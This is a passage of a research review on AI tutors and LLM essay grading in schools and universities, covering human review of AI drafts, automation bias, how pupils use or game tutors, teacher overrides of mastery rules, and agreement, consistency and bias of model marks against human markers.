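Researchers disagree about how much the relationship with a human matters. Susanna Loeb, one of the researchers on the reading trials, says in the SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* that no solid research shows AI tutoring working at scale in the United States. Matthew Kraft, an economist at Brown University, told Langreo (2026), in *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, that personalised learning can succeed without a sustained tutoring relationship, and that structured software looks promising where schools organise its use well. The two views are compatible, and regular sessions may help pupils more than a friendly tutor they rarely see.

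### When teachers have full control

*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, 2026) provides the best reason to doubt the common assumption that keeping a human in the loop protects learners from bad AI. The researchers randomly gave some teachers in a chain of Turkish middle and high schools an AI tool for teaching support, while others worked as usual. Most teachers used AI to prepare lectures, syllabuses and exercises. They had full authority over when to use the tool and what to bring into class.

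Their pupils' interest in learning for its own sake fell by 0.11 SD, and pupils found the lessons less enjoyable, interesting and important. Average achievement did not change, but according to FutureEd's *From the Field*, achievement and confidence both fell among pupils whose teachers had classes with lower marks before the experiment. The achievement result comes from external standardised exams, so harsher marking by those teachers can't explain that drop in achievement.

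Teachers may well have passed on AI material with little revision, but the researchers neither observed lessons nor analysed the material. Motivation fell more among pupils whose teachers already used AI heavily. Those teachers may have checked the material less, or just used the tool more.

This pattern is nearly the reverse of Tutor CoPilot's, where the weakest tutors' pupils gained most. One possible reason is that Tutor CoPilot gave a few short suggestions, based on expert practice, for a problem the tutor was already looking at. A weak tutor can probably recognise a good question more easily than write one. Judging whether a whole lecture will interest a class is harder, and a teacher who struggles to plan good lessons may also struggle to spot a dull one. No one has tested this explanation, but if it is right, the power to reject AI material is less useful to teachers when rejecting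 it well takes the same skill as making it.

### A system designed to make people check

FeedbackWriter, which helps teaching assistants at the University of Michigan comment on essays, is designed to make approval slightly harder. For each marking criterion, GPT-4o highlights the relevant sentences, judges whether the essay meets the criterion and drafts a comment. The box for the final comment starts empty, so nothing reaches the student until the teaching assistant inserts a suggestion or writes something else.

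In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested the system with 354 undergraduates and 11 assistants in an economics course. They randomly assigned some assistants and their classes to use the AI for the first essay, then swapped the groups for the second. Students submitted a draft, received comments and revised it.

Students' essay revisions scored about five percentage points (0.5 SD) higher when assistants had AI suggestions. However, an AI scored the revisions using the same criteria and method that had produced the suggestions, so students may partly have learned to fix the problems that AI flags. The groups did not differ significantly on a later test of the same economics, marked by people who didn't know which feedback each student had received.

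### Automation bias and the meaning of a high approval rate

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output with too little checking. A reviewer may approve a bad suggestion, or overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it. Similarly, the graduate students in Singh and colleagues' experiment missed the programming mistakes that the AI's hints didn't cover.

None of the trials with teachers and tutors measured automation bias directly, though FeedbackWriter came closest. The assistants in that trial said they formed their own judgement before looking at the AI's. They preferred an AI that was too strict to one that was too lenient, and one admitted they might skip a weak passage if the AI had rated it as good.

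Some of the AI's mistakes seem to have got past the assistants, who overturned 11.3% of its judgements. An expert who spent more than 13 hours separately checking 60 essays disagreed with 15.4% of the AI's judgements. If both rates hold for the whole course, then out of every 100 judgements, the assistants missed at least four that the expert would have rejected, even if every override was correct. That would be about a quarter of the AI's mistakes. The estimate is rough, because the expert and the assistants may have understood the criteria differently.

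Assistants overturned about 4.7 judgements per first draft on the first essay and 0.7 on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer marking criteria, which they say made the AI more accurate. Fatigue is a less likely explanation, because the assistants who used the AI for the second essay had not used it for the first. But the 15.4% covers both essays together, so we can't use it to confirm that the AI improved that much.

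An approval rate can't distinguish good drafts from weak checking. Here are two invented reviewers, each with 1,000 drafts:

| | Careful reviewer, good drafts | Careless reviewer, poor drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a serious fault | 50 | 200 |
| Serious faults the reviewer fixes | 45 | 40 |
| Sound drafts changed for style | 195 | 200 |
| Drafts approved unchanged | 760 | 760 |
| Serious faults that reach pupils | 5 | 160 |

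Both approve 76% of drafts, about the same as the LearnLM supervisors, but the second lets through 32 times as many serious faults.

The LearnLM supervisors were probably closer to the first, since someone who deletes a single emoji has at least read the message. The model also had the correct answer and an explanation of the pupil's likely misconception, which should make mathematical errors rare. The researchers report only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, including one that gave a pupil's answer as "Certain" when it was "Impossible".

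That count of five errors shows that tutors caught some mistakes, but not how many they missed. It comes from a review of the drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten, so it would not include an error that a tutor approved without noticing.

To find out how many errors reviewers miss, someone else would have to check a random sample of the drafts they approved. A school or company could also plant known errors in the drafts and count how many the reviewers catch, as long as it removed the missed ones before pupils saw them. Recording how long each approval took would also help, because a reviewer who approves a page of algebra in two seconds can't have checked it.

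### The cost of human review

Carefully reviewing AI output can use up the time that the AI saves. Assistants using FeedbackWriter wrote more comments than those without it but spent about as long on grading. EducationHQ's *Teachers spend ‘ironic’ amount of time re-working AI material* describes a similar problem among Australian teachers. AI gave one legal studies teacher in Victoria exam questions with instruction words that the state's exams don't use, and definitions that didn't match its curriculum.

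The LearnLM team estimated the cost of supervision by combining session times with a small simulation, in which six tutors helped six others who played pupils. Sessions in which a tutor supervised the AI took longer than those with a tutor alone (5.1 minutes compared with 3.9), but tutors could handle 3.5 supervised sessions at once instead of 2.3. Supervision therefore raised a tutor's estimated output from about 35 sessions an hour to 41 and cut the cost per session from £1.00 to £0.86.

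At eight messages per session, 41 sessions an hour means about 330 messages, or one every 11 seconds. The supervisor has that long to read the pupil's reply, judge the draft and perhaps rewrite it. The simulation ended when a tutor pressed a help button or left a "pupil" waiting for more than a minute, so it measured how many chats tutors could keep up with. It didn't measure how well they checked the drafts, which is the part of the job most likely to suffer as the number of chats grows.

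The AI cost less than half a penny per session. Nearly all of the £0.86 spent per session paid for the human supervisor, so a provider could cut the cost by more than 99% by removing the supervisor. This gives providers a strong incentive to do that, or to give each supervisor more chats until the checking becomes a formality.

If 25 pupils in a class needed help at once, approving every message would take about seven supervisors working at the simulation's pace. A teacher working alone can read a random sample of the chats or only those the software flags. A random sample shows roughly how often the AI makes mistakes, but leaves most of them uncorrected. Flagging makes better use of the teacher's time, but only if the software can detect its own mistakes.

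## Records of how pupils and teachers use the control they have

In ordinary lessons, pupils can ignore an AI tutor's help or find ways to get answers out of it, and teachers can overrule its decisions about when a pupil moves on. The software's logs record much of this behaviour, often for thousands of pupils over several years.

### Pupils who can ask for help

Khan Academy is an American website of lessons and practice exercises, and Khanmigo is the LLM tutor it launched in 2023. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested the two together for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, the same district as the NUMI trial. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the schools included other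 practice software without a chatbot.

The program used each pupil's latest test scores to choose their exercises, and teachers could adjust its choice. Khanmigo asked questions and gave hints but did not give answers. Pupils decided whether to talk to it.

Pupils in the chosen grades gained 1.3 national percentile ranks more per term than the others, or about 0.06 SD over a school year. The gain was only 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, when pupils practised more, though the difference between the years could be due to chance. These averages include pupils who left the remedial sessions because their scores had improved. For pupils who took part throughout the second year, Oreopoulos and Low estimate the gain at 0.14 SD.

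Pupils might have gained about as much without Khanmigo. Each hour of practice in the trial raised scores by about 0.007 SD. An earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo, by Eames and colleagues, found gains of about 0.005 SD per hour on average and 0.009 SD in the classes that used their practice time best. Khanmigo may explain some of the difference from that average, especially as Eames and colleagues found smaller gains for weaker pupils, and the Tennessee pupils were behind their grade. But regular supervised sessions could explain it just as well. The trial can't separate the two because no group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo.

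The tutor is unlikely to have contributed much, because pupils seldom used it. Oreopoulos and Low matched logged messages to exercises for 563 pupils in the second year. Of these pupils, 96% messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil did so on only a third of the days they practised and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

| What pupils sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
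|---|---|
| A number or short phrase in answer to its question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer, or similar | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The short answers may show a lack of interest, but they are also the natural reply to a tutor that keeps asking questions. Pupils who sent nothing may have asked the adult in the room instead, since the sessions had only about four to eight pupils. One pupil told Khanmigo to give the answer because they had already got the question wrong and there was no point in doing it again. If other pupils think the same way, how a program scores mistakes may affect whether they want help with them.

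For most of the trial, pupils had to click to open Khanmigo. On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy set the chat to open automatically shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils sent messages, even after mistakes, or in how many they sent once they had started. Pupils still had to think of something to say, and the new default apparently didn't steer them towards accepting help, although Borchers and colleagues argue that defaults do.

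Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, told Chalkbeat that its tutor, Khanmigo, had been a "non-event" for most students. The organisation has since redesigned the site so that Khanmigo becomes active during practice without being asked. The trial ended before that change reached the schools, so it doesn't show whether a tutor that acts unasked would do better. It does suggest that if the tutor helps only when asked, pupils will make most of their mistakes without discussing them with it.

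### Pupils who want the answer

Pupils who do use a tutor's help may use it to avoid the work. Researchers use the term "gaming the system" for exploiting how a program works to get through it without learning. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2004 study by Baker and colleagues for the two main forms of gaming, abusing hints and guessing systematically. Jonas could click through all three hints for 1/2 + 1/3 and copy the last one, or he could enter 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 and so on until the program accepted 5/6.

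Gaming the system seems to be very common among students. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Vanacore and colleagues in which 94% of students did it. That figure doesn't show how often each student did it, which matters because a pupil who tries it once is a much smaller problem than one who does it every day.

Counting these cases also requires a judgement about motives, which logs don't record. A pupil who clicks straight to the last hint may want to copy it or to study it as a worked example, and the clicks are the same in both cases. A long pause before the next step suggests that the pupil is studying the hint, but the pupil could also be distracted.

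A pupil can ignore an LLM tutor's questions. Neagu and colleagues used a language model to score 9,490 tutoring conversations from nine collections. Students in real courses and on learning platforms followed the tutor's guidance less than the "students" in conversations that developers use to test tutors. Many of those test conversations are partly or wholly artificial. Neagu and colleagues argue that ignoring the guidance isn't always bad, because a student may have a sensible goal that the tutor's designers didn't foresee.

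How students use a tutor also seems to depend on whether it is optional or part of the coursework. Kobler and colleagues analysed 500 conversations from university courses. Where the tutor was optional, 59% of the semester's interactions took place in a single exam week. Where it was part of the coursework, students often pasted in assignment questions word for word. The courses differed in subject and in the tutors they used, so the comparison can't show that making a tutor optional causes last-minute use.

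### Students who can switch the guardrails off

Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, studied 885 students in an introductory programming course at a large university in the Australasian region. During one week of the course, the students worked on three short tasks with a chatbot that explained ideas but wouldn't write code. A "See Solution" button removed that limit, and the instructors told students they were welcome to use it.

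Half the students never pressed the button. Another 18% used it for one task, 18% for two and 14% for all three. Students who used it for all three averaged 66 in the course's supervised exams, while the other groups averaged 72 or 73. A few solutions in one week's lab can hardly have caused that gap, so weaker students were probably more likely to need or want the solution.

Students most often said they used the button because they were stuck or wanted to check their work. Some blamed the deadline, but the logs show that about half of those who started on the last day used the button, much the same share as on most earlier days. One student asked for less control, writing "don't give us the option to be lazy".

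The study may overestimate how many students reject guardrails. The solution button sent the text of the problem to the model, but the guarded chatbot didn't receive it, so students who wanted help with the actual task had a good reason to press the button. The instructions for the first task also told students to ask the chatbot to write the code, which it was bound to refuse.

Giving a tutor with guardrails more information may not make it more popular. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026) reports a trial of four programming assistants with 132 students. The students gave the worst ratings to the assistant that taught by asking questions and knew what they were working on. Younger learners may react more strongly. Hou and colleagues cite a study by Westbye and colleagues in which school pupils with a tutor that only asked questions went from doing the minimum to refusing.

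Students who give up on a tutor that withholds solutions can easily find a chatbot that will do the work for them. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, classified 14,637 replies from an ordinary chatbot to students in an American university course on AI. Of these replies, 55% gave a complete solution, another 40% gave a detailed explanation, and only 0.3% were hints. This is a practical argument for including a solution button in the tutor, since instructors can see when students press it but not when they open ChatGPT in another window.

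### Practice since ChatGPT

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) searched ten years of ALEKS records for signs that students were using chatbots outside ALEKS. They compared mathematics word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which require reading a plot and moving parts of it on the screen. ALEKS added no AI tutoring of its own in this period, so any change in how students practised had to come from elsewhere.

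After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to the time they spent on graph problems. Over nearly three years, the decline reached 31% in high school, 27% in college and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in grade 5. Older students do more of their work unsupervised and have easier access to chatbots, which would explain their larger declines.

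Students might just have become more efficient, so the researchers also examined a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use. Some students take it under supervision and others take it alone.

| Change on word problems, relative to graph problems | Supervised test | Unsupervised test |
|---|---|---|
| Time per question | No detectable change | 11.6% less |
| Odds of a right answer | 25% lower | 85% higher |

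If 60% of students would otherwise have got a question right, these changes in the odds would mean about 53% did so under supervision and 74% without it. The supervised result is much less certain than the results about time. It comes from about 6,700 answers, and its margin of error runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds.

Rismanchian and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that owns ALEKS, never observed anyone using AI, and their practice records and placement data came from different students. They argue that AI use is the only explanation they can find for the whole pattern, but two separate causes could also produce it. Students could have used chatbots during the unsupervised test, while something else, such as weaker reading after the pandemic's school closures, lowered their supervised scores on word problems. Copying from a chatbot during practice is still a plausible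 cause of the lower supervised scores, because the Turkish trial showed that it can lower unaided scores.

Copying answers also gives students unintended control over pacing. Three pasted answers in a row would meet even the stricter mastery threshold in the ALEKS experiment. The program would appear to decide when the student moves on, but its decision would depend on a chatbot's answers. Rismanchian and colleagues suggest using more problems that are hard to paste, but warn that this is becoming less effective as AI gains the ability to see images and control a browser. A short supervised check before the program credits a pupil with a whole unit would be harder to evade, though it would take up class time.

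### Pupils who practise without progress

Some pupils do all the practice a mastery rule requires and still don't reach the standard. Joseph Beck and Yue Gong called this wheel-spinning in a 2013 paper.

A streak rule can hold such a pupil for a very long time. If p is the chance of getting each question right, and p never changes, the average number of questions needed for three right answers in a row is:

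(1 − p³) ÷ [p³ × (1 − p)]

A pupil with an 80% chance needs about five questions, but one with a 25% chance needs 84.

A different weakness of standard knowledge tracing is its assumption that every problem gives every pupil who lacks the skill the same chance of learning it, however many problems the pupil has already failed. If that chance is 10%, only about 12% of pupils who start without the skill should still lack it after 20 problems, and about 1.5% after 40. The model can't represent a pupil who learns nothing from the problems, perhaps because they never understood what a fraction is.

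A pupil who games the program can look the same in the logs as one who is stuck. Many programs count a hint request as a wrong answer, so a pupil who clicks through the hints on every step will practise for a long time with a low estimate of mastery. More of the same problems are unlikely to help either pupil, because the stuck one needs a different explanation and the other needs a reason to try.

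Sales and Pane (2019), in *The Role of Mastery Learning in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, explain that Cognitive Tutor automatically promotes pupils who still haven't mastered a section after many problems. This spares them more repetition, but sends them into the next section without skills they may need there. By the time they are promoted, their results are good evidence that the software's teaching isn't working, but don't show why. Alerting a teacher at that point seems better than promoting the pupil automatically or setting more problems.

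### Teachers who move pupils on

Teachers using Cognitive Tutor can also move a pupil to a new section, whatever the program's estimate of mastery. In *Mastery Learning in Practice*, Israni, Sales and Pane (2018) studied how teachers used this power in the large trial of the algebra course, using logs for 4,460 pupils in 18 high schools. The trial gave schools only the support they would normally get, so the logs should reflect ordinary use fairly well.

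Pupils often left sections without showing mastery, and many worked on units out of order. Some of the reordering came from schools rather than individual teachers. In the second year, schools in Texas, Kentucky and Michigan requested their own versions of the course, usually to fit state standards or test dates.

Israni and colleagues found signs of three reasons why teachers moved pupils before they had mastered a section. Each would distort a simple comparison between the pupils who moved and those who stayed:

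| Teacher's reason | Who moves | Problem for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| To help pupils catch up with the class | Pupils who are struggling | They would probably have scored lower anyway |
| To get past easy material | Pupils who are ready for harder work | They would probably have scored higher anyway |
| To cover a topic before a state exam | Groups of pupils at the same time | Few similar classmates stay behind |

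After allowing for differences they could measure, Israni and colleagues concluded that moving pupils on early probably lowered their scores on the final algebra test. They judged this result fairly robust to differences they hadn't measured. But a log doesn't record what the teacher knew, such as that a pupil had stopped trying or been ill for two weeks. The estimated effect also varied widely between classrooms, so some teachers may have used this power well.

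This finding seems to conflict with the NUMI trial, in which Oreopoulos and colleagues found that a mastery rule alone brought no benefit a week later. The results may differ because the decision affected pupils for different lengths of time. Leaving one exercise early does little harm within a week, but pupils who leave several algebra sections early may struggle with everything that builds on them.

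Teachers overrode the mastery rule much more often in the trial's second year, which was also when the course raised high school scores. Pupils used the software for a median of 24 hours that year, down from 33, but covered slightly more units. Teachers may have learned when to overrule the program, or the overrides may have done some harm that better teaching elsewhere in the course outweighed. Different pupils took part each year, so comparing the two years can't show which explanation is right.

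Another analysis of the same trial also raises doubts about how much the mastery rule contributed. As Israni and colleagues summarise it, Sales and Pane found that pupils more likely to master their sections may have gained less from the course than pupils less likely to. But pupils who master sections easily might have learned algebra well from any course, so this doesn't mean mastery is useless.

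A trial could test teachers' overrides more directly. Teachers would mark the pupils they wanted to move on, and the program would move a random half of them at once and the rest two weeks later. Because teachers chose both groups for the same reasons, a difference in later scores would show whether moving sooner helped or harmed pupils.

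## Comparisons of automated and human grading

Most decisions that software makes about a pupil start from a mark. When Jonas's AI tutor marked his unusual but valid homework solution wrong, it also lowered its estimate of his mastery, so he may get practice he doesn't need.

A wrong mark usually does little harm if it only guides practice, but a mark that counts towards a grade stays on the record unless someone challenges it. In a public examination, one mark can decide whether a pupil passes, and the marker has never met the pupil. Exam boards therefore check their markers. According to *How GCSE and A Level marking works*, a British government guide to the exams that pupils in England take at about 16 and 18, examiners who mark on paper send samples to a more senior examiner. If the samples fall short, the board may stop the examiner from marking and give the scripts to someone else.

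### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of essays that get the same mark from the software and a human. Adjacent agreement also counts marks that are one point apart, so it can be high just because most pupils get middling marks. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, tested 18 language models on essays marked from 1 to 6. The models matched the human mark on only 36% to 49% of the essays, but came within one point on 82% to 95%. A program that gave every essay a 3 would have come within one point on 85%.

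Correlation measures whether two markers put the essays in a similar order. It doesn't measure whether one is harsher than the other, so software that scored every essay ten points lower than the teacher did would still correlate perfectly with the teacher's scores.

Researchers therefore often use quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which treats a two-point gap as four times as bad as a one-point gap and allows for agreement by luck. Let O be the number of essays that got mark i from the human and mark j from the software. Let E be the number that would have done so if the software had handed out the same marks at random. Then, adding up over every pair of marks:

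QWK = 1 − [sum of (i − j)² × O] ÷ [sum of (i − j)² × E]

A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) gives the usual standards for automated scoring as above 0.70 for acceptable agreement and above 0.80 for strong agreement.

In an invented example, a teacher and a program both mark the same 100 essays from 1 to 5. The program agrees with the teacher on all the middling essays but never gives a 1 or a 5.

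| Teacher's mark | Essays | Program's mark | Squared gaps, total | Total expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 46 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| 3 | 40 | 3 | 0 | 24 |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 32 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 46 |
| All | 100 | | 20 | 180 |

QWK is 1 − 20/180, or 0.89, which counts as strong agreement, even though the program gave the wrong mark to all ten of the best essays and all ten of the weakest. An average can also hide errors in one group of pupils. If the program marked 90 pupils exactly as the teacher did, but gave a 2 instead of a 3 to ten pupils writing in their second language, QWK would be 0.96.

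### How closely language models match trained markers

Automated essay scoring is much older than language models. Project Essay Grade, from 1966, predicted human marks from features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Later programs learned from large sets of essays that people had marked. A language model can mark an essay from written criteria without being trained on such a set, so a teacher working alone can use one.

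*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies of language models as essay markers and found that their agreement with human raters, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. The studies used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 most often, and both are now well out of date. Only three studies focused on primary school pupils.

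Newer models still vary a lot. Rangel and Davalos tested 18 models on 1,000 argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10. These models were open-weight, so a school can run them itself instead of sending pupils' writing to an outside company. None reached 0.70 for agreement with human markers. The researchers also tried four of Anthropic's models on 50 of the essays. The best, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 0.748, about the same as the agreement between two human markers, but with so few essays its true score could be anywhere from about 0.59 to 0.85.

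In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. They used a fifth of the assignments to choose each model's instructions and the rest to test the models.

| Work marked | Marker | QWK with the human marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 American school essays | 18 open-weight models | 0.27 to 0.60 |
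| 50 of the same essays | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.75 |
| American school essays, whole collection | A second human | 0.75 |
| 106 assignments, Cambridge | Best of three models | 0.61 |
| 138 assignments, Nottingham | Best of three models | 0.41 |
| 364 assignments, Manchester Metropolitan | Best of three models | 0.33 |

The models' average error was also larger at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge, and the mix of strong and weak work explained only about 12% of that gap. The rest could come from differences in the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking, which may have been less consistent at one university than the other. A good result elsewhere is therefore weak evidence of how a model will mark the work of a school's own pupils.

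The instructions given to the models also affected their grading. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 versions, and none was best for all three models. Giving Gemini the university's full marking criteria made it less accurate. Whoever picks the model and writes its instructions therefore has some authority over every mark, and may not know which students those choices helped or hurt.

Rangel and Davalos report that programs trained on marked essays from the American collection reach 0.78 to 0.80, better than the language models they tested. That approach is better suited to a public exam, where thousands of pupils answer the same question, than to a teacher who sets a new essay every fortnight.

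### Marks that bunch in the middle

Language models tend to avoid very high and very low marks. In Rangel and Davalos's study, 97% of the open-weight models' marks were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human marks. The models gave an average of 4.0 to essays that people had given a 6, and 2.15 to those given a 1. Corsi and colleagues found the same pattern at all three universities. Work that human markers gave a First (70 or above) got about 12 points less from the models on average, and work they marked below 50 got about 12 more. A ten-point difference between two students' human marks shrank to about three points in the models' marks.

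Part of this apparent bunching comes from luck in the human marks. An essay with a 6 is more likely to have had a generous marker than a harsh one, so even a perfect marker would give such essays a bit less on average. Sunkavalli (2026) checked for this in *LLM Judges as Raters*, using American school essays that two trained people had marked independently, by sorting the essays by the first person's marks and comparing the models' marks with the second person's. Measured this way, the bunching was clear in two of the four essay tasks, absent in one and reversed in another.

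Chance variation in human marks also can't fully explain why the models' marks were less spread out in Rangel and Davalos's study. The typical model's marks had only 62% of the spread of the human marks. Removing the chance variation would shrink the human spread to about 86% of its original size, by a rough calculation from the agreement between human markers.

Corsi and colleagues explicitly instructed the models not to squeeze marks into the middle, but this improved none of the three. Stretching the marks out afterwards restored the spread but raised the average error, because it stretched the mistakes as well. Checking the marks against another company's model doesn't help much, since all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent.

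Rangel and Davalos had more success with calibration, which uses a sample of human-marked essays to work out how to convert the software's marks into human ones. They calibrated on 100 essays, combining three models' marks with each essay's length. QWK rose to 0.758, and the method correctly marked 71% of the essays that people had given a 5 or 6, compared with 9% for the best model alone.

But essay length accounted for much of this result. Calibrated in the same way, length alone reached 0.688, higher than any open-weight model's own marks did. Longer essays may be better, or markers may be too easily impressed by them. Either way, a pupil who worked out the formula could gain marks by padding, and Rangel and Davalos advise against using length in decisions with serious consequences.

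### The same essay, marked again

*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) found only weak agreement between three runs of the same model on the same university work. Newer models seem more consistent. When Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times, between 87% and 99% of the assignments stayed in the same degree class, depending on the model.

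Even so, small changes in grading can affect many students. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) had one model grade 435 handwritten exam scripts four times. The class average barely changed, but only 49% of the students got the same total every time. A university that checked only the average wouldn't notice that the other students' totals depended on the run.

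A marker can be consistent and still make systematic errors. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Code with a human marker on 20 handwritten university exams. The correlation was 0.97, but the AI's marks were 0.68 higher on average, which matters mainly to students near a grade boundary.

Sunkavalli found much larger differences when 12 models marked 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national exam at the end of secondary school. On its 1,000-point scale, the most generous model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest averaged 189 below. All 12 had similar correlations with the human marks, from 0.47 to 0.56, so a school that chose a model by its correlation would not have known how generous or harsh it was. The human marks are a questionable standard because they came from practice websites that don't identify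 their markers, but the 219-point gap between the two models doesn't depend on them.

Harsh grading does the most harm near a pass mark. For one of the American essay tasks, Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 4 out of 6 and treated one trained person's marks as correct. The other trained person wrongly failed 4% of all essays, while the typical model wrongly failed 66%. Calibration helps, but not enough to let these models decide who passes. On the Brazilian essays, it cut one harsh model's wrongful fails from 56% of all essays to 10%, but the model then wrongly passed 16%.

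The best current models may be closer to human standards than the ones Sunkavalli tested, but each new version can change the standard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A school that switched to the newer version over the Christmas holidays would have seen its pupils' scores fall in January even if their writing was no worse. Re-marking the same 20 essays after each update would usually have detected four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli studied. Detecting the smallest change would have taken about 100 essays.

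### Differences by language background and ethnicity

Marking errors that consistently disadvantage one group of pupils don't cancel out over a year, as random errors tend to. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested a version of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 trained on 480 marked essays. The model marked 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, by people with 11 first languages. The test's own markers had put each essay in a low, medium or high band. Within every band, the model gave higher marks to writers with European first languages than to writers with East Asian ones. The bands are broad, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in the essays, but such a consistent pattern would worry me if I ran a school with many East Asian pupils.

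An essay can reveal a pupil's background even with the name removed. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) drew on a collection of more than 25,000 students' argumentative essays and found that GPT-4o could, to some extent, tell a writer's first-language background from the essay alone. Its marking errors for non-native writers were larger when it correctly identified them as non-native. Prejudice could explain this, but essays with the clearest signs of a second language may also be harder to mark.

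The evidence on ethnicity is thinner. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) compared errors for Asian and non-Asian writers across several language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. Most differences were small, though they reached 5% on two types of essay. Because the comparison groups all non-Asian writers together, it can't rule out bias against Black pupils, for example. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reports racial bias in a GPT model's feedback on a third-grade essay, but one essay can't show how common the problem is.

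Some bias comes from information the software doesn't need. According to *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), the now outdated ChatGPT 3.5 tended to give lower marks to imaginary eighth-graders when the prompt mentioned a low-income background or an under-performing public school. Schools can avoid this problem by leaving such details out of the prompt.

### How well human markers agree

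Human markers also disagree with one another. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier research on British psychology degrees in which the correlation between two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. Their best model's correlation with the human marks was 0.67 at Cambridge, within that range, but about 0.46 at Nottingham and 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan, just below it.

Public exams have the same problem despite their checks. FE Week, a British news outlet for colleges, used the exam regulator's reliability figures to examine 120,026 grade 3s in GCSE English, a grade that in practice counts as a fail. A senior examiner would have given the same grade in only about 61% of cases. If the errors went equally in both directions, about 23,400 of these students should have passed. The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* (2026) gives a higher figure.

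Teachers can be biased as well. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) cites studies of racial and gender bias in teachers' marks, and of the halo effect, in which a teacher's earlier experience of a student influences later marks. Software can't be influenced in this way if it has no information about the student. A general impression of an essay can still affect its marks for each criterion, but when Sunkavalli compared models and people on the same essays, this effect was no stronger in any model than in the more affected of the two human markers.

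It would be unfair to reject software just because it makes mistakes, since human markers make them too. But different people make different mistakes, so a second marker has a fair chance of catching the first one's. If one model marked every script in a national exam, the same mistake could affect every pupil who wrote in a certain way, and running the model again would mostly repeat it.

### Teachers who see a suggested mark

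A school could have software suggest marks for a teacher to confirm, but the teacher may anchor on the suggestion, settling near the number they have just seen. For example, a teacher who would have given an assignment 74 might see a suggested 62, a typical error for First-class work in Corsi and colleagues' study. If the teacher settles halfway between the two, the student gets 68 and misses a First, even though a human made the final decision.

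A good experiment would show suggested marks to some markers and not others, and make some of the suggestions deliberately wrong. Little direct evidence of this kind exists, because research on AI-assisted grading has mostly concerned comments rather than marks. In *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) studied 1,349 pieces of AI feedback that 117 teachers could edit before students saw them. About half the teachers never changed anything, and only about 10% edited more than two-thirds of the feedback they received. Like the LearnLM supervisors' approval rate, these figures don't show how carefully the teachers checked the feedback.

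An easy precaution is for the teacher to decide on a mark before seeing anything from the AI. Mahinpei and colleagues used this order in a trial that Walker and colleagues summarise. Eleven teaching assistants on an American machine learning course graded each student's work before seeing an optional AI-drafted comment, so the draft couldn't have influenced the mark. The drafts made them about 11 percentage points more likely to leave a comment.

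That trial gives little reason to expect time savings, though. The assistants wrote longer comments and spent about as long per character as they did without drafts. The assistants who used FeedbackWriter didn't finish faster either. Teachers interviewed for *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) said that AI sped up the first round of feedback, but they described checking, revising and explaining that feedback.

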